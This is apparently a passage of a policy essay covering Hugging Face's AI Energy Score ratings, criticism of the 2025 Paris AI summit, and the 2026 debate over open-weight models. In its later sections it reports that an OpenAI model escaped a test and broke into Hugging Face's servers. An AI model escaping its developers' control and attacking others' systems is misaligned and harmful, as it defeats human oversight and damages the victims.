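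The score measures the energy a model uses in operation, not in training. Under the method published by AI Energy Score, testers assemble 1,000 queries for each task, drawn equally from three existing datasets. They run the model on Nvidia H100 processors, one query at a time, and repeat the test ten times. The result is the average energy used by the graphics processors, in watt-hours per 1,000 queries. For each task, the testers divide the range between the lowest and highest results into five equal bands. Models in the lowest band get five stars and those in the highest get one. Testers rate text-generation models within three size classes.

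For example, AI Energy Score rated two of OpenAI's open-weight speech recognition models. Whisper-tiny used 13.44 watt-hours, and whisper-large-v3 used 86.68, about 6.4 times as much and the most of any model rated for the task. The most efficient model used 0.62, so the range is 86.06 watt-hours and each of the five bands is about 17.2 wide. Whisper-tiny gets five stars because it falls within the lowest band, which ends at about 17.8, and whisper-large-v3 gets one. Over a million similar recordings, choosing the smaller model would save about 73 kilowatt-hours.

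The star ratings are less informative than the energy measurements. One very inefficient model stretches the range so much that nine of the thirteen speech models fall in the five-star band. Whisper-tiny is one of them, although it used more than 20 times as much energy as the most efficient model. The stars also don't measure accuracy, which users have to check separately.

A company cannot work out its electricity bill from the score. Commercial services usually process many queries together, which takes less energy per query than the test does, but the score also excludes the energy used by memory, networking and data centre cooling. Because the test conditions are standard, the figures are useful mainly for comparing models.

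### Closed models and the second edition

Hugging Face can test an open model automatically, but the maker of a closed one won't want to hand over its weights. The project therefore offers a container, a sealed package of testing software that the developer runs on its own H100 processors. A script checks the hardware, and the developer uploads only the resulting logs. Under the conditions reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *AI Energy Score*, the developer agrees to publish the energy data and confirms that the logs are unaltered and that the tested model represents the version in commercial use. Running the test in-house protects trade secrets, but the project has to trust the developer that the tested model is representative.

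The project planned to update the ratings every six months. Hugging Face expected the second edition in September 2025, but it appeared in December, with a new category for reasoning models. Fortune (2025) reported the main finding of Luccioni's team, that reasoning models used on average 30 times more power than models that had no reasoning or had it switched off.

Some differences were much larger than the average. SmolLM3-3B, a small model from Hugging Face, used 18.35 watt-hours per 1,000 queries in ordinary text generation and 12,791 when reasoning, nearly 700 times as much. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which has about 40 times as many parameters, used 8,504 at its highest reasoning setting. If a small model reasons at great length, it can lose the environmental advantage that the signatories of the open letter had hoped smaller models would have.

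Hugging Face said at the launch that it especially wanted to rate closed models with millions of daily users. Salesforce promised to be the first developer to disclose figures for its own closed models. The December 2025 ratings include its TextBase-70B but no GPT-5, Claude or Gemini models. The only OpenAI and Google models rated are ones whose weights the companies have published, and Hugging Face tested OpenAI's gpt-oss models itself.

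The container keeps a model's weights private, so secrecy about the weights can't fully explain closed developers' reluctance to take part. Energy figures would help competitors estimate what each query costs, and Google runs Gemini largely on its own chips rather than the Nvidia processors the test requires. Developers also have little to gain from volunteering for a rating that might be poor. The project's staff drafted contract clauses that would let business customers demand a score from their suppliers, which would put more pressure on closed developers than a voluntary ranking does.

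## Safety advocates' criticism and the replies, February 2025 to December 2026

Rob Reich, a senior fellow at Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, called ROOST the "bright spot" of the Paris summit because it combined openness with safety. He was unhappy with most of the rest, and complained in Stanford HAI's *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights A Shifting Policy Landscape* (2025) that safety had become "an afterthought". He attributed this to French ambition, DeepSeek's success and an open-source movement that had turned discussion toward "distributed innovation". This seems to be the closest any prominent critic came to criticising Delangue, though Reich named neither him nor Hugging Face. The others criticised the French hosts, the governments and the summit statement.

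Several critics called the summit a "missed opportunity", but they disagreed about what it had missed. Some wanted urgent work on the most capable models. Others cared more about the harm AI was already doing, and a few of them were glad that human extinction got less attention.

### Amodei, Tegmark and Roose on urgency

Dario Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the closed Claude models. In a statement that Anthropic published after the summit, he predicted that "possibly by 2026 or 2027", and almost certainly by 2030, AI would amount to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He meant that its effect would resemble the sudden appearance of a new state full of highly intelligent people. Because time was short, he wanted the next summit to put these issues first:

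- Democracies should keep the lead in AI, which requires more attention to the supply of chips and chipmaking equipment.
- Governments should deal with the misuse of AI for weapons and with the dangers of AI acting on its own. They should enforce openness about companies' safety plans and help outside evaluators measure the risks.
- Governments should monitor AI's effects on work and eventually ensure that everyone shares the gains.

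None of these demands mentions open models. The summit neglected the second demand most, since its statement set no tests or risk thresholds. The third is a little unfair to the French, who had made the future of work one of their five themes. Amodei has commercial interests too, as tighter control of chips would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. But he could also cite the International AI Safety Report, which many academics with no product to sell helped write.

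Amodei was blunter on the podcast Hard Fork. According to Reece (2025), a blogger who transcribed the passage, he warned officials and company leaders that in 2026 and 2027 people would look back on the summit, and that "some people are going to look like fools".

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist, heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology. He called the summit statement weak and silent on security threats. *'Devoid of any meaning'* (Davies, 2025) quotes him as saying that "appeasing words that lack substance" were a step backwards for international cooperation. His institute had urged countries not to sign.

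In *5 Notes from the Big Paris A.I. Summit* (2025), Kevin Roose, a technology columnist for the New York Times, wrote that policymakers could not seem to grasp how soon powerful AI might arrive. Demis Hassabis had just said in Paris that AI could match people across many domains within five years, while officials talked about "multi-stakeholder engagement". Roose compared them to "policymakers on horseback, struggling to install seatbelts on a passing Lamborghini". He granted that the industry's forecasts might be badly wrong, but thought officials should at least ask what rules they would need if AI could improve itself or carry out cyberattacks unaided.

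Roose also spoke to Delangue and quoted him without criticism. Delangue said DeepSeek "has shown that all countries can be part of A.I." and that now "the whole world is playing catch-up". These are his only known public remarks from Paris that week, and they are about DeepSeek, not the summit.

Anne Bouverot, the French envoy who organised the summit, criticised "exaggerated fears" in her opening remarks. Sundar Pichai, head of Google, told the audience that "the biggest risk could be missing out", according to Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025). Neither remark addressed Amodei's timetable. If his dates were right, governments needed to prepare, however large the benefits.

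Events have since supported the critics on this point. In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which had signed the summit statement. Hugging Face and OpenAI both published accounts of the incident, and the technology news site Techdirt discussed it on its podcast. One of Roose's hypothetical questions had become a practical one in 17 months. His other question, about AI that improves itself, had also become less remote. Willison (2026) reports in *Open letters about AI development* that by August Anthropic was producing 80 per cent of its code with its own coding tool, and OpenAI had used one of its models to cut the cost of running its services by 20 per cent. A "country of geniuses" is too vague to date exactly, but Amodei's earliest dates look much less far-fetched than they did in Paris.

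### Why Britain and the United States did not sign

Tegmark thought countries had not signed the summit statement because it was weak. He was at least partly right about Britain. A government spokesperson said Britain agreed with much of the statement, but that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not do enough to "address harder questions around national security". Downing Street denied that it was following the Trump administration. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, which reported these comments, added that Britain had signed other agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity.

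Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, was not convinced by this explanation and said it was hard to pinpoint what in the text the government disagreed with. The spokesperson had not said which security questions were missing. UKAI, a trade body, welcomed the refusal partly because it kept open the chance to work closely with American partners. Downing Street said that consideration had not influenced the decision.

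The American objections were different. According to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, the United States reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateral cooperation and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Vice President JD Vance told delegates that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry", and that nobody would win the AI future by "handwringing about safety". A stronger passage on safety might have won Britain's signature, but it would probably have given the Americans another reason to refuse.

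Some safety advocates got the result they wanted when the United States declined to sign the summit declaration, though the American government had even less interest in safety rules than the French did. Wildeford, in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, was glad that neither the United States nor Britain had signed such a disappointing text. Daniel Eth, a commentator quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*, had argued beforehand that the United States should not sign if the text left out weapons and loss of control.

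### Present harms, deregulation and climate

David Leslie, who directs research on ethics at the Alan Turing Institute in London, also found the summit statement inadequate, but for different reasons than Amodei. He told Davies that it did not properly address "real-world risks and harms" that had become obvious as companies released generative AI to the public. He also thought governments should have talked more about fair trade between large technology companies and smaller countries, and those countries' access to computing power. Jessica Galissaire of the French think tank Renaissance Numérique thought words such as "sustainable" and "inclusive" had no meaning without shared definitions. On fundamental rights, she said, the signatories had "just committed to talking more".

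Angela Müller and Matthias Spielkamp, who run the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, objected to the summit's whole direction in *AI Action Summit in Paris*. They complained that many of the initiatives called for bigger models, more infrastructure and looser regulation, and offered nuclear power as the answer to any worry about energy. Vance's remark that he liked the summit's "deregulatory flavor" confirmed this for them. They welcomed Current AI, but dismissed the Coalition for Sustainable AI as window-dressing because it placed no enforceable obligations on its members.

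Hugging Face was a founding member of that coalition. Müller and Spielkamp did not mention the company, but their criticism, unlike Amodei's or Tegmark's, applies to something it joined. Closed developers' reluctance to volunteer for the AI Energy Score partly supports their criticism.

Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, an American research group, attended as delegates and made nearly the opposite complaint to Roose's. In *Statement from AI Now Co-EDs Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West*, they warned that the "false urgency" of an international AI race would push aside the public interest in favour of a handful of firms. Amodei had asked for urgency partly so that democracies would win such a race.

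The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that had signed the summit statement and sat on the summit's steering committee, defended the wider agenda. It argued that France, by "widening the aperture", had drawn thousands of people and hundreds of organisations into the debate. It called the signatures of some 60 governments, including China's, a positive sign for responsible and open AI. This partly answers Leslie, because small countries can't easily raise the problem of access at a meeting they don't attend, but it doesn't answer Amodei. CSIS noted that the size of the meeting made agreement harder, and that some European officials were disappointed enough with the results to consider asking for an end to the summits.

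Others welcomed the change because they thought the earlier summits had focused on the wrong risks. MacCarthy (2025), who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, considered human extinction a far-fetched risk that distracted governments from real ones. His title, *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*, refers to Tegmark's complaint that Paris had "guillotined" the work begun at Bletchley. In *The Paris AI Summit*, the Oxford academics Tasioulas, Cofone and Green agreed that moving away from existential threats was "a welcome shift", but they still called the meeting a missed opportunity.

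MacCarthy's argument is a poor defence of the statement the governments signed. He counted chemical and biological weapons made by non-experts and new kinds of cyberattack among the real risks, and wanted public institutes to keep testing models for them, but the statement did not mention weapons. He also praised Britain, which had refused to sign, for renaming its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute soon after the summit. He took cyberattacks seriously but not the risk of a model escaping its developer's control. The July 2026 break-in makes that distinction harder to defend, because it was a cyberattack by a model that had escaped in this way.

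India kept the wider agenda when it hosted the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. The organisers chose "People, Planet, and Progress" as their themes and set up seven working groups, including one on safe and trusted AI and another on access to AI resources, which Leslie had wanted governments to discuss. Amodei attended, but the issues he had wanted at the top of the agenda were not given that priority. The Partnership on AI could point out that this was the first of the summits hosted by a Global South country. Safety advocates could reply that governments had not returned to frontier risk as their main subject, despite a year of rapid progress in AI.

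### Delangue's case in 2026

Mitchell Baker, chairwoman of Mozilla and a member of the summit's steering committee, disagreed with safety advocates, who had assumed that openness and safety were at best separate subjects. In Mozilla's *Paris AI Action Summit*, she wrote that openness is "essential" to safety, but she hardly explained how. She also counted the 109 billion euros that Macron had announced for computing infrastructure as progress toward public AI, though a data centre can run closed models as easily as open ones.

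Delangue gave fuller reasons in a 2026 interview with Turing Post, an AI newsletter. His main fear was still the concentration of power. If governments slow open source down, he said, "one, two, or three companies" could dominate AI and capture all the value, without creating enough jobs to replace those that AI destroys. He put more weight on jobs and competition than in 2023, when he talked mainly about democratic oversight. AlgorithmWatch also fears that a few companies will dominate, but it wants smaller systems built for particular problems rather than wider access to enormous ones.

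He did not object to companies keeping their models closed, but it frustrated him when they used safety as an excuse, since he thought "the real reason" was usually commercial. As evidence, he said that a few days after Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, its restricted cybersecurity programme, Hugging Face began receiving sales emails from companies connected to the programme. He accepted that some people sincerely believe in restricting access.

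Vance had said much the same in Paris. He told the delegates that when a "massive incumbent" asks for safety rules, governments should ask whom the rules would benefit, a remark that eTrade for all took as a turning point in the debate. Wildeford replied that large technology companies mostly lobby against regulation. Reich thought DeepSeek's success had disproved the charge of protectionism, but a company facing a cheap new rival has more reason to seek protection. The better reply is that a warning can be true whatever the company's motive, and Bengio and other academics had raised the same dangers.

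Delangue's own motives need the same scrutiny. Hugging Face had passed 100 million dollars in annual recurring revenue by July 2026, according to the introduction to the podcast *Hugging Face's CEO on Open Source AI* (Delangue, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026). By November, the chip maker Nvidia was due to buy the company for 12.93 billion dollars. When Jensen Huang, a strong supporter of open models, stepped down as Nvidia's head, Delangue reaffirmed his commitment to open source, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Hugging Face défend l'IA open source après le départ de Jensen Huang* (2026). Nvidia has reason to keep the site open because it sells more chips if more people run models. Still, the purchase would place the main public library of open models under one of the most powerful companies in AI, which is awkward for Delangue because he warns against concentration.

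Delangue told Turing Post that restricting open source would be "a mistake for the US – and frankly for any country". He credited American leadership in AI to open research, especially Google's publication of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. He predicted that a country that slows open source will lose its lead within months or a few years. Stan (2026) reported in *Hugging Face CEO* that Chinese models made up 41 per cent of downloads from Hugging Face by August 2026, and that Delangue complained that American laboratories were working in silos.

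When the interviewer also asked about bioweapons and deepfakes, he responded by talking about cybersecurity. He said defence works when there are more defenders than attackers, when attacks cost more than protection, and when people can repair systems quickly. He thought that if only a few people had a powerful model, defenders would have to go without it, and that the danger would be even greater if the model leaked. He recalled that OpenAI had once called GPT-2, a language model from 2019, too dangerous to release, and said "now we laugh about it".

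This is a serious argument about software, where a defender with a good model can find and fix a flaw before an attacker uses it. It is much weaker for biology, because developing and distributing a vaccine takes far longer than updating a server. The GPT-2 example shows that OpenAI misjudged one weak model, which is little evidence about models that can break into a company. Delangue didn't say what anyone should do if an open model turned out to give real help with a pathogen after thousands of people had downloaded it.

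Delangue also seems to have become more critical of restricted release. He told Congress in 2023 that Hugging Face limited access to sensitive models, but in 2026 he said that small, restricted releases often give a "fake impression of control and safety". In another interview, about Anthropic's Mythos model, however, he thought it fair for Washington to seek more transparency from the largest developers, but warned against extending the burden to start-ups and universities.

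### Recalling a model, in practice

Both sides gained new evidence in the summer of 2026. On 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the episode. The withdrawal showed that a government can recall a closed model quickly. Recalling an open-weight model would have been impossible, as RAND's president had pointed out to Delangue in Congress.

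The episode also showed what Delangue means by dependence. Anthropic's customers lost the models for nearly three weeks because of a decision they had no part in, while anyone running an open-weight model on their own machines could keep using it. For a foreign government or company, that is a strong reason to want open models. But open models put users out of reach of justified orders as well as arbitrary ones, so a government cannot have the benefit without the risk.

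The July break-in at Hugging Face is equally hard to count as evidence for one side. OpenAI had not released the weights of the model that did it, so withholding the weights had not contained the model. Hugging Face used a Chinese model during the investigation, Stan reported. In September Delangue told the United Nations Security Council that closed models had failed to defend his company and that "the danger is asymmetry", according to Goodtech's *« Le danger, c'est l'asymétrie »* (2026). This is the best evidence he has produced for his view that defenders need models they control.

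Hugging Face knew whose model had attacked it, and OpenAI worked with it on the response. It would have had no such partner if the attacker had been an anonymous person using a downloaded model of the same ability. Bolt (2026) reported in *Even After an AI Cyberattack* that Delangue still thought existing cybersecurity laws were probably enough to govern AI. Those laws can be used to punish an attacker whom the police identify, but they can't remove a dangerous model from circulation and would do little good if the first attack were catastrophic.

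Microsoft organised an open letter defending open-weight models, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, dated 24 July. Eventually 235 companies and organisations signed it, including Nvidia, Amazon and, later, OpenAI. Willison names only a few signatories, and Hugging Face is not among them, so it is unclear from his account whether it signed. He read the letter as an attempt to discourage the US government from restricting open models. Such restrictions were a reasonable worry after what had happened to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

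The letter's argument is close to Delangue's. Its signatories wrote that outsiders can't always detect when a closed model fails, and that relying on a few providers creates "single points of failure". They argued that open models let many researchers find weaknesses, build safeguards and "improve them over time". The last claim is true only of new versions, since the copies people already have don't change.

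Anthropic did not sign the letter. In a reply three days later, Amodei warned that people could misuse models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and that authoritarian governments might build stronger models than America's. He called for action against large-scale distillation, which the letter had defended as normal practice. He also wrote that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". The next day, 1,324 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI research. Safety advocates had hoped the summits would produce this kind of cooperation.

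Given Amodei's denial, he and Delangue disagree less than their language suggests. Neither asked for a ban on open models or said that every company must publish its own. They still disagree about whether anyone should be able to stop a particular release. Testing models before publication would answer the objection about recall, at least for the dangers that testers know how to look for, but it would also give whoever ran the tests some of the concentrated power that Delangue fears. He has not proposed a way to test models without concentrating power, and the export-control order in June gave him some reason to distrust the US government to run the tests.
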